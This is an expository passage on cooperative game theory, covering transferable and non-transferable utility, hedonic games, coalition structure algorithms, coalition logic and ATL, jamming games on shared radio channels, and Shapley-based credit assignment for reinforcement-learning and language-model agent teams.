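*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) shows how much a theory can depend on payments between players. In Heitzig's model, players sign and cancel binding agreements over time. They can always all gain by signing one agreement that covers everybody, because transfers of any size let them share the surplus. Without transferable utility, such an agreement would still last once signed, but many of the results on whether the players ever sign it would fail. He notes that getting to a signed agreement is hardest for automated negotiators, which can make new offers within seconds and so lose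 very little by waiting.

### Benefits that can be copied

Some benefits can be copied but not divided. Suppose two hospitals train a diagnostic model on their combined records and each gets a copy. Hospital A's own model is right in 80 percent of cases, hospital B's in 60 percent, and the joint model in 85 percent. Cooperation therefore raises A's accuracy by 5 percentage points and B's by 25. Giving B a worse copy would not improve A's, so without payments the set $V(\{A,B\})$ consists of (5, 25) and everything below it. Its graph has a square corner, as does the graph for a married couple in Gale and Shapley's model.

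Now suppose that preparing its records costs A the equivalent of 8 points. The payoffs become (−3, 25), and A refuses. If a point is worth the same sum of money to both hospitals and they can pay each other, the pair is worth 22 points, and B can persuade A to join by paying it more than the value of 3 points. The TU form can therefore describe an indivisible good if the parties can divide the money value of its benefits.

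Payments are unnecessary if sharing data has no drawbacks and more data always makes the model better for everyone. Every agent then prefers the grand coalition to any other group, so nobody wants to leave it. This no longer holds if some members' data make the model worse for others, as may happen when hospitals treat very different patients. If the members are competitors, one member, A, may also gain when another, B, has a weaker copy of the model. Restricting B's copy then transfers some utility to A, though B probably loses more than A gains.

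### Ranking groups and achieving goals

When each group can do only one thing for its members, a designer can replace payoffs with rankings. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it might join, including the group that contains only itself. An outcome is a grouping, which puts every agent in exactly one group. The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* define four kinds of stability:

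- **Core stability.** No set of agents would all prefer to form a new group together.
- **Nash stability.** No agent would prefer to move to another existing group or to be alone.
- **Individual stability.** No agent can make such a move without harming a member of the group it joins.
- **Contractual individual stability.** No agent can make such a move without harming a member of the group it joins or the group it leaves.

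Nash stability is the right test when agents can join any group without permission, and individual stability is the right test when a group's members can refuse newcomers. In one example from the notes, agents 1 and 2 most prefer to be together, but each would rather be alone than in a group with agent 3, who always prefers a larger group. The grouping {1, 2}, {3} is core-stable and individually stable. No grouping is Nash-stable, because agent 3 would join the other two, and they would leave any group that included it.

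The reverse can also happen. Suppose that agent 1 likes agent 2 best, agent 2 likes agent 3 best and agent 3 likes agent 1 best. Each agent prefers being in a pair with either of the others to being in a group of three, and prefers a group of three to being alone. The grand coalition is Nash-stable, since an agent that leaves will be alone. But any two agents would rather leave together, and the core is empty.

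Agents can always reach a grouping that is contractually individually stable. Each permitted move helps the agent who moves and harms nobody, so the agents can never return to an earlier grouping, and the moves must end.

Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne introduced qualitative coalitional games in 2004 for agents that either achieve a goal or don't. Each agent has a set of goals and is satisfied if its coalition achieves any one of them. The characteristic function lists the sets of goals that each coalition can achieve. For example, two scheduling assistants can book a room for one day. One assistant's user can come on Monday or Tuesday and the other's on Tuesday or Wednesday, so the coalition can satisfy both by choosing Tuesday. This form cannot represent a user's slight preference for Monday over Tuesday. Dowell combines qualitative coalitional games with hedonic games by letting agents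 rank teams, each made up of a coalition and the goals it sets out to achieve.

### Writing the game down

With 20 agents, a TU game has 1,048,575 worths. In a hedonic game of the same size, each agent ranks 524,288 groups, for a total of about 10.5 million entries. In a general NTU game, each coalition needs a set of payoff vectors with up to 20 dimensions. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) studies how agents can fairly share the work of computing the worths, but sharing doesn't reduce the number they have to compute.

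Many games have a much shorter description than a list of every coalition's worth. In a weighted graph game, each pair of agents has a number, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers for the pairs inside it. A game with twenty agents needs only 190 numbers. Each agent's Shapley value is half the sum of the numbers for the pairs that include it.

A graph cannot describe effects that involve three or more agents at once. With the numbers 15, 6 and 8, it gives the right worth for each pair of vans, but it makes all three together worth 29. Marginal contribution nets solve this with rules that apply to any coalition containing certain agents:

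$$\{1,2\}\to 15,\qquad \{1,3\}\to 6,\qquad \{2,3\}\to 8,\qquad \{1,2,3\}\to -14.$$

A coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers in the rules that apply to it, so the coalition of all three vans is now worth $29-14=15$. These numbers are the dividends from Harsanyi's method. The Shapley value divides each rule's number equally among the agents named in the rule, which gives van 1 $7.5+3-4.67\approx5.8$, van 2 about 6.8 and van 3 about 2.3. Rules can also require that certain agents be absent.

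| Description | What the designer specifies | Games it covers | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph | A number for each pair | Only those built from pairs | Easy | Never empty if no number is negative; otherwise hard to check |
| Weighted voting | A weight for each agent, and a quota | Some games in which coalitions win or lose | Hard, unless the weights are small | Easy if all agents stay together |
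| Marginal contribution net | Rules about who is present or absent | All TU games | Easy | Hard |

Here "easy" means that some algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than a power of the description's length. Elkind and colleagues point out that no method can describe every game briefly, because there are far more games than short descriptions. A net, for example, may need as many rules as there are coalitions.

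A designer can also group identical agents. If a fleet has ten large vans and ten small ones, a coalition's worth depends only on how many of each kind it contains, so the designer needs 121 worths instead of about a million.

In hedonic games, the simplest way to store preferences compactly is for each agent to rank only the groups it prefers to being alone. An agent that will work with just five others, one at a time, needs five entries. Another way is to use additively separable preferences, where each agent assigns a number to every other agent and ranks groups by the sum of the other members' numbers.

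### Finding the best groups

When agents share an owner, the owner wants the grouping with the largest total worth. Finding it is called coalition structure generation. This is trivial if worths are superadditive, since the grand coalition is then best. But larger teams are often harder to coordinate, so worths may not be superadditive. The search can then be difficult, because even twenty agents can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways.

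The standard algorithm avoids listing them. Let $f(C)$ be the largest total that the members of $C$ can reach by dividing themselves into groups. Then

$$f(C)=\max\Bigl\{v(C),\ \max_{C'\cup C''=C}\bigl[f(C')+f(C'')\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $C'$ and $C''$ are nonempty and do not overlap. The algorithm computes $f$ for single agents, then for pairs, and so on up to the grand coalition. In each split that it considers, every agent is in $C'$, in $C''$ or outside $C$, so the number of steps is about $3^n$. For 20 agents, that is 3.5 billion.

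If the algorithm can only look up one coalition's worth at a time, the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the input is instead the full table of $2^n$ worths, $3^n$ steps is about the 1.6th power of the table's length. The algorithm is therefore fast relative to its input, and the difficulty is the size of the table.

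For decades, $3^n$ was the best general bound. *Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* (2024) gives a method that takes about $2^nM$ steps when the inputs are integers no larger than $M$, which helps only when $M$ is small. Stoian's *Truly Sub-$3^n$ Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering* (October 2026) removes that restriction for integers and proves an expected running time of about $2.9987^n$, or $2.9997^n$ without randomness. Two years earlier, Stoian had conjectured that no such improvement was possible.

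Stoian applies his algorithm to database queries, but it also finds the best groups. It takes two functions $f$ and $g$ and computes, for every set $S$,

$$h(S)=\min_{A\cup B=S,\ A\cap B=\emptyset}\,[f(A)+g(B)].$$

If both functions are $-v$, the result is minus the largest total that $S$ can reach with at most two groups. Repeating the operation on its own result raises the limit to four groups, then eight, so five rounds are enough for 20 agents. The improvement matters only for theory, since $2.9987^{20}$ is less than 1 percent below $3^{20}$, and the factors these formulas leave out are likely to outweigh that gain.

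Theoretical bounds can be poor predictors of speed in practice. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) mentions an algorithm that has a theoretical running time of $2^n$ but took $6^n$ in tests. It lists three hybrid algorithms, ODP-IP, ODSS and BOSS, as the fastest exact methods at the time.

A designer who lacks time to find the best grouping can settle for one whose total is guaranteed to reach some fraction of the best. Sandholm and colleagues proved that if no worth is negative, searching all groupings of $n$ agents into at most two coalitions finds at least $1/n$ of the best total. Every coalition appears in one of these groupings, so the search finds a total at least as large as the highest single worth. The best grouping has at most $n$ coalitions, so its total is at most $n$ times that worth. For 20 agents, this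 means checking 524,288 groupings to guarantee one twentieth of the best total. Also checking the grouping in which everyone is alone raises the guarantee to one tenth. Results are often far better when worths follow a pattern. For example, *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that fast methods very probably come close to the best total under a simple random model of worths.

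### Finding a stable grouping

In a hedonic game, a stable grouping may not exist. Coralio Ballester proved in 2004 that deciding whether a game has a Nash-stable grouping is NP-complete when agents submit preference lists. The same is true of core stability and individual stability. Some special cases are easy, such as marriage games, where Gale and Shapley's procedure quickly finds a stable outcome.

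Checking a proposed grouping for Nash stability is easy, because each agent only has to compare its group with the other existing groups and with being alone. Checking for core stability may require looking at every coalition that could form. If agents' preferences are given as lists, going through the lists is enough. With additively separable preferences, checking core stability is coNP-complete, so a computer can quickly confirm an objection but may have no quick way to confirm that none exists. Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2013 that deciding whether a game with additively separable preferences has a core-stable grouping is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP.

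Qualitative games are hard for a different reason. If a logical formula describes which goals a coalition can achieve, deciding whether the coalition can satisfy all its members is as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logical puzzles with $n$ variables always require time exponential in $n$. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). A disproof would not show that computers can solve all NP problems quickly (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The hardness results therefore hold whether or not the disproof is correct, but if it is correct,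 any lower limit on running time that assumes the hypothesis would lose its support.

### Groups of language-model agents

Several recent studies let language models form groups or bargain. Some of these studies assume transferable utility. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested agents compensate one another according to their Shapley values. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies Shapley values to agents with different skills, but tests its method only on synthetic data.

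In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), Wang, Chiu and colleagues study the preferences a hedonic game might start from. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one of six partners for a task. The instructions described the partners' personalities and stated that all six were equally capable. In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious partner 69 percent of the time, the open-minded one 22 percent and the anxious one 9 percent. For creative tasks, it always chose the open-minded one. In another 225 trials, when the model had a personality of its own, it chose a partner like itself less often than chance would predict. It did not choose the agreeable partner in any of the 375 trials. The partners did not get to choose, so the experiment doesn't show which groups would be stable. But if many agents rank the same few partners first, most of them will have to work with a partner they ranked lower.

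Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let six agents form groups to answer questions. The agents ran on models from 2024, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each coalition $S$ has a value $v(S)$, but the game is still hedonic because every member gets an equal share, $v(S)/|S|$, and cannot bargain over it. Guo and colleagues tested six methods, with 400 episodes for each. The groupings were Nash-stable in 41.8 percent of episodes when the models simply stated their preferences, in 58.4 percent when they reasoned step by step, and in 73.2 percent when the prompt told them to compare skills, coordination costs and shares.

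These percentages rely on the models' own answers about whether they wanted to move, not on the payoff formula. The formula takes the group's best score for each of three skills, averages the three, and subtracts $0.15\,k^{1.3}$ for a group of $k$ agents. With the scores Guo and colleagues list, every agent gets at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any larger group. Under the formula, the only Nash-stable grouping therefore has each of the six agents alone. The experiment provides weaker evidence for the stability of the resulting groups than for the claim that careful prompts make models' stated preferences more consistent.

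Political bargaining usually has no side payments. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, use language-model agents to simulate the negotiation of political coalitions. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tests a simpler case in which three representatives vote on plans with fixed payoffs. One representative requests a plan, another decides which plan to put to the vote, and all three get a fallback payoff if it fails. One game had these payoffs:

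| Plan | Proposer | Representative who made the request | Third representative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The vote had to be unanimous, so the second representative blocked the proposed plan, and everyone got the fallback. If the points had been money that the parties could pass to one another, the proposed plan would have been the best of the four. The proposer could have paid the second party 25, making the payoffs (52, 58, 71), and every party would have done at least as well as under the requested plan.

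Majority rule lets any two representatives impose a plan on the third. When GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and each left one party worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

Ali then had Qwen3-Next-80B play 60 games under unanimity. The models voted sensibly, approving all 37 proposals that would help everyone, and the party that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. They were much worse at making proposals. Proposers offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, and in 31 when they could see how many parties would gain from each plan. Choosing among the four plans at random would have produced about 30 such offers.

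## What do multi-agent systems assume about agents outside the coalition?

The vans and hospitals could refuse to work with one another, but they had few ways to harm one another. In many engineered systems, agents can do harm, as when one program locks a file that another needs or one radio drowns out another. To work out what a group of agents can achieve, the designer of such a system has to assume something about what the agents outside the group will do, as an economist does.

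### Proving what a group can bring about

Engineers who verify software want to prove that a system will behave properly whatever happens around it. Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed around 1999, lets them state what a group of agents can do. If $\varphi$ is a statement about the outcome, the formula $[S]\varphi$ means that coalition $S$ can bring it about that $\varphi$ is true. In a strategic game, this holds if

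$$\exists\,\sigma_S\ \ \forall\,\sigma_{N\setminus S}:\quad \text{the outcome of } (\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S}) \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

This is alpha-effectiveness with a statement in place of a payoff vector. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) presents the logic as a formal treatment of that notion. The main difference is that agents in the logic do not randomise.

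In the emissions game, firms 1 and 2 can guarantee that each gets at least −6 by emitting nothing. They can guarantee firm 1 at least −5 if firm 1 emits one unit and firm 2 emits nothing, and they can guarantee firm 2 at least −5 by switching roles. But they cannot guarantee both firms at least −5 at once, so $[S]\varphi$ and $[S]\psi$ can be true when $[S](\varphi\wedge\psi)$ is false. Without randomisation, a payoff vector $x$ is in $V_\alpha(S)$ exactly when $S$ can guarantee that every member $i$ gets at least $x_i$.

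Two coalitions with no members in common can always combine their powers:

$$[S]\varphi\wedge[T]\psi\ \rightarrow\ [S\cup T](\varphi\wedge\psi).$$

This is superadditivity in logical form. It requires that any two groups can carry out their plans at the same time. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption, along with two others. For example, if a charging station has room for only one robot, two robots may each be able to dock there, but not at the same time.

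An engineer can also start from a list of what each coalition can bring about, without writing down any strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the conditions under which some strategic game fits such a list when there are finitely many outcomes. Superadditivity must hold, and no coalition may be able to bring about a contradiction. Every coalition must be able to bring about whatever is true in all outcomes, as well as anything that follows from something it can bring about. All the players together must be able to bring about anything that is not already certain to be false.

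### Guarantees over time

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends the idea to systems that run for many steps. The formula $\langle\langle S\rangle\rangle\Diamond\varphi$ means that $S$ can ensure that $\varphi$ is true at some point, and $\langle\langle S\rangle\rangle\Box\varphi$ means that $S$ can keep it true forever. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines these formulas using a game between two sides. In every round, one side chooses moves for the members of $S$, and the other side then chooses moves for everyone else. The members may react to earlier rounds but not to the outsiders' current moves. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) notes that coalition logic is essentially the one-step part of ATL.

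In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, a train starts outside a gate and can ask for permission to enter. The controller can grant the request, deny it or postpone the decision. Once the train has permission, it can enter or give the permission up.

| Who acts together | Can they ensure that the train enters at some point? | Can they ensure that it never enters? |
|---|---|---|
| The train alone | No | Yes |
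| The controller alone | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

A program can answer these questions by working backwards. For the first, it starts with a set containing the state in which the train is in the gate. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can ensure that the next state is in the set, until there are none left to add. For the train alone, it adds the state in which the train has permission and then stops, because the controller decides what happens after a request. For the train and controller together, it also adds the state after a request and then the starting state. The running time is proportional to the size of the model, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description.

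The controller in this model may have no reason to deny every request, but ATL does not represent agents' reasons. This is usually an advantage for verification. Alur and colleagues describe a memory system that several processors share. An older logic could express only that the processors can cooperate so that one of them eventually reads and writes, while ATL can express that this processor will get access whatever the others do. Such a guarantee still holds when engineers connect a component to new ones, because it already allows for anything the new components might do.

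Since agents cannot randomize, the order of moves matters, as it does in matching pennies. Suppose a process sets a variable $x$ to true or false while its environment sets $y$. The environment can ensure that $x$ and $y$ are equal only if it sees the new $x$ first. To model an environment that sees the new $x$ first, Alur and colleagues give it four moves instead of two: set $y$ to true, to false, to the same value as $x$, or to the opposite value. A modeler who thinks an agent can react therefore adds the reactions to the agent's moves and keeps the alpha definition.

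The logic can also express beta-effectiveness. A coalition $S$ is beta-effective for $\varphi$ if it has a suitable reply to everything the outsiders might do. This is true exactly when the outsiders cannot force $\neg\varphi$, written $\neg[N\setminus S]\neg\varphi$. With only two moves, the environment is beta-effective for making $x$ and $y$ equal, because the process cannot force them to differ, but the environment is not alpha-effective for making them equal.

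These methods are hard to apply to language-model agents. Basic ATL assumes that every agent sees the full state of the system. If agents see only part of it and remember what they have seen, no algorithm can answer every ATL question. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the realistic case for language models, which do not see one another's reasoning. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a lighter method for negotiations, in which a program checks each message against fixed rules as the agents send it. The program can catch protocol violations, but it cannot prove what a coalition could achieve.

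### Jamming a shared channel

In communication networks, hostile outsiders have a physical meaning. Suppose several users send data to one receiver at the same time, and the receiver picks up the sum of their signals plus some noise. User $i$ can transmit with power up to $P_i$, measured in units of the noise. In La and Anantharam's *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* (2004), users bargain over data rates by threatening to jam the channel. The worth of a coalition is the total rate, in bits per use of the channel, that it can secure while all the outsiders jam it:

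$$v(S)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Bigl(1+\frac{\sum_{i\in S,\;P_i>J}P_i}{1+J}\Bigr),\qquad J=\Bigl(\sum_{j\notin S}\sqrt{P_j}\Bigr)^2.$$

$J$ is the power of the outsiders' combined signal. It can exceed the sum of their separate powers because they send matching waveforms, whose amplitudes add up. The formula omits members whose power is below $J$, because jammers that strong can imitate a member's signal, and the receiver then cannot tell which signal is genuine.

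Madiman (2008), in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, compares this formula with the rate a coalition can reach when outsiders are silent, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sum_{i\in S}P_i)$. An intermediate case is that outsiders send their own data at full power, which the receiver treats as extra noise. For three users with powers of 16, 4 and 1, the rates are as follows:

| Coalition | Outsiders are silent | Outsiders send their own data | Outsiders jam |
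|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2.04 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| User 2 | 1.16 | 0.14 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Users 1 and 2 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Users 1 and 3 | 2.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Users 2 and 3 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0 |
| All three | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

When user 1 is alone, for instance, the jammers' amplitudes are 2 and 1, so $J=9$ and the worth is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\tfrac{16}{10})\approx0.69$.

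The rates with silent outsiders are physical limits, so user 3 cannot send more than 0.50 bits even on an empty channel. The users can achieve any division of the total that keeps every coalition within its limit, and all these divisions are in the core of the jamming game. For example, if users 2 and 3 get at most 1.29 together, user 1 gets at least $2.23-1.29=0.94$. This is what user 1 would get if the others sent their own data, and it is more than the 0.69 that user 1 can secure against jamming. The same subtraction shows that every coalition gets at least what it can secure against jamming.

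The core therefore allows a wide range of divisions. The Shapley value gives the users about 1.43, 0.57 and 0.22. It is in the core here, but La and Anantharam showed that for some other power levels it is not. They proposed a different rule, under which a weaker user gets what a stronger user would get if the stronger user's power fell to the weaker user's level. If all three users had a power of 1, they would share a total of 1 equally, so user 3 gets 0.33. If users 1 and 2 both had a power of 4, the total would be 1.66, and each would get 0.66 after user 3's 0.33. User 2 therefore gets 0.66, which leaves about 1.23 for user 1. The division under this rule is always in the core, although its calculation doesn't use the jamming threats.

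One reason to assume that outsiders jam the coalition is convenience. Otherwise, a coalition's rate could depend on how the outsiders group themselves, and *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) calls jamming a neat way to avoid that complication. Chou and Yener have a better reason in *The Gaussian Multiple Access Wiretap Channel with Selfish Transmitters* (2024). They want to guarantee a secret rate without restricting what outsiders may do. In their model, the jammers help an eavesdropper. If the eavesdropper receives 5 percent of user 1's power, the rate that user 1 can secure alone falls from 0.69 to 0.27. One form of jamming is the worst for the coalition whatever the coalition does, so it makes no difference whether the coalition or the jammers move first.

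The objection from McKinsey's game applies to all these worths. A user who jams the channel sends no data, and the formula does not include that loss.

### When users can share a data rate

Whether a rate is transferable depends on the receiver. Suppose only users 1 and 2 transmit. The receiver can decode user 1's data while treating user 2's signal as noise, subtract user 1's signal, and then decode user 2's data. User 1's rate is then 1.04 and user 2's is 1.16. In the opposite order, the rates are 2.04 and 0.15. The total is 2.20 either way, and the users can reach every division in between by switching between the two orders. Within that range, one user's loss is the other's gain, as transferable utility requires. But user 2 cannot get more than 1.16, so describing the pair by its total alone overstates its options.

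*Coalitions in Cooperative Wireless Networks* (Mathur, Sankar and Mandayam, 2008) studies a network in which each transmitter has its own receiver. In some of its models, groups of receivers pool their signals while all the transmitters keep sending data. Outsiders then cause the same interference however they group themselves, so the analyst does not need to assume that they are hostile. If the receivers in a group decode their signals jointly, the rate is transferable and the grand coalition is stable.

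If they use simpler linear detectors, each user gets a particular signal quality and cannot transfer any of it to others, so the game needs the NTU form. The grand coalition is still stable with one common type of detector, but for another, Mathur and colleagues prove stability only when signals are strong compared with the noise.

Transmitters can cooperate too, and a coalition's rate then depends on how the outsiders cooperate, so Mathur and colleagues assume that the outsiders jam the coalition as badly as possible. All the transmitters together still reach the largest total rate, but in a numerical example with three links the core is empty. *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) instead uses a partition function, which lets a coalition's value depend on how the outsiders are grouped. With one type of receiver, the grand coalition was stable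 at every noise level in the calculations, but with a receiver that decodes users in a fixed order, it was stable only when signals were weak.

### What an absent agent does

In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. When a whole team receives one reward, the designer must work out how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. The Shapley value is an obvious way to do this, but calculating it requires a worth for every smaller team. Since those teams may never have worked alone, the designer must decide what the agents outside each one would do.

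Suppose robots A and B carry boxes along a corridor, and together they move 10 an hour. When B stands still, it partly blocks the corridor, and A moves only 2. If someone takes B away, A moves 8. Robot A waits at the side, so B moves 4 whether A is idle or gone. A third possibility is that an absent robot follows an average of its past behaviour, here working half the time and standing still the other half. In the table, $v(S)$ is the number of boxes the whole team moves:

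| An absent robot | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | $v(\{A,B\})$ | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is removed | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Stands still | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Follows its average behaviour | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Robot A gets more credit than robot B if an absent robot is treated as removed, and less under the other two conventions. Under the average-behaviour convention, the credits add up to 6 instead of 10, because two robots behaving as usual already move 4 boxes.

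Each convention suits a different purpose. Removal suits an owner deciding whether to sell a robot. Standing still is more relevant for training, because a robot can choose to wait but cannot remove itself. The average shows whether a robot's action was better than its usual behavior.

In all three cases, the absent robot follows a fixed rule, much like the outsiders in the equilibrium delta and eta functions, though the rule need not come from an equilibrium. The remaining robots usually keep the behaviour they learned in the full team, as a coalition does under eta. Their calculated worth may therefore be lower than they could achieve with time to adapt.

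*Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) measured how much the convention matters in simulated games by replacing an absent agent's action with no action, a random action, or the action of a randomly chosen player. The Shapley values under no action differed from those under another player's action by 73.1 units of reward on average, while the two random methods differed from each other by 20.5. Agents that moved at random did damage, for example by stripping trees of all their apples so that nothing grew back. The paper therefore recommends no action as the most faithful method. That recommendation is sensible only where an idle agent is harmless, so it would not suit a task in which an idle agent blocks a corridor.

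Researchers had several Shapley-based training methods before they turned to language models, including the one in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated battle in which one of three agents ran away. Its method gave that agent almost no credit and gave the two fighters nearly equal credit. In a similar scene, an older method, QMIX, gave the most credit to the agent that fled. These examples show that Shapley-based credit can be easier to interpret, but not that it always trains better teams.

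In teams of language models, one agent often depends on another's text, so the convention for absent agents matters even more. Suppose a planner and a solver complete 80 percent of their tasks together, and the planner alone completes none. If the solver completes 20 percent without a plan, the planner's Shapley value is 30 percentage points. If the solver instead gets a standard plan in the planner's absence and completes 60 percent, the planner's value is only 10 percentage points.

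*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes using Shapley values to train such teams as an open problem. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that combines three rewards. Each agent receives a shared reward for the accuracy of the team's answer, a reward based on its own Shapley value, and a reward for using tools well. With the shared reward alone, an agent that contributed nothing would receive as much as the others. SHARP then adjusts each agent's score by comparing it across a group of attempts.

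Exact Shapley values would require results for every possible team on every task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes three alternatives. SHARP examines only a sample of coalitions, M-GRPO compares the results of differently composed teams, and LLM-MCA uses a language model to assess each agent's contribution from the agents' whole conversation. LLM-MCA avoids extra runs, but the model still has to estimate what would have happened without an agent, without a set convention for doing so.

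With self-interested agents, $v(S)$ counts only the members' own payoffs, and the convention for absent agents determines who pays whom. *Shapley-Coop* uses a two-agent game called Escape Room, in which both agents have the same Shapley value. Suppose, for example, that one agent loses 1 by holding a door open and the other gains 10 by escaping through it. If an absent agent does nothing, neither can gain anything alone and together they gain 9. Each should get 4.5, so the agent that escapes pays the other 5.5. If an absent agent is instead assumed to hold the door, the agent that escapes can gain 10 alone. The Shapley value then gives it 9.5 and the door-holder −0.5, so the door-holder would do better to let the door close.
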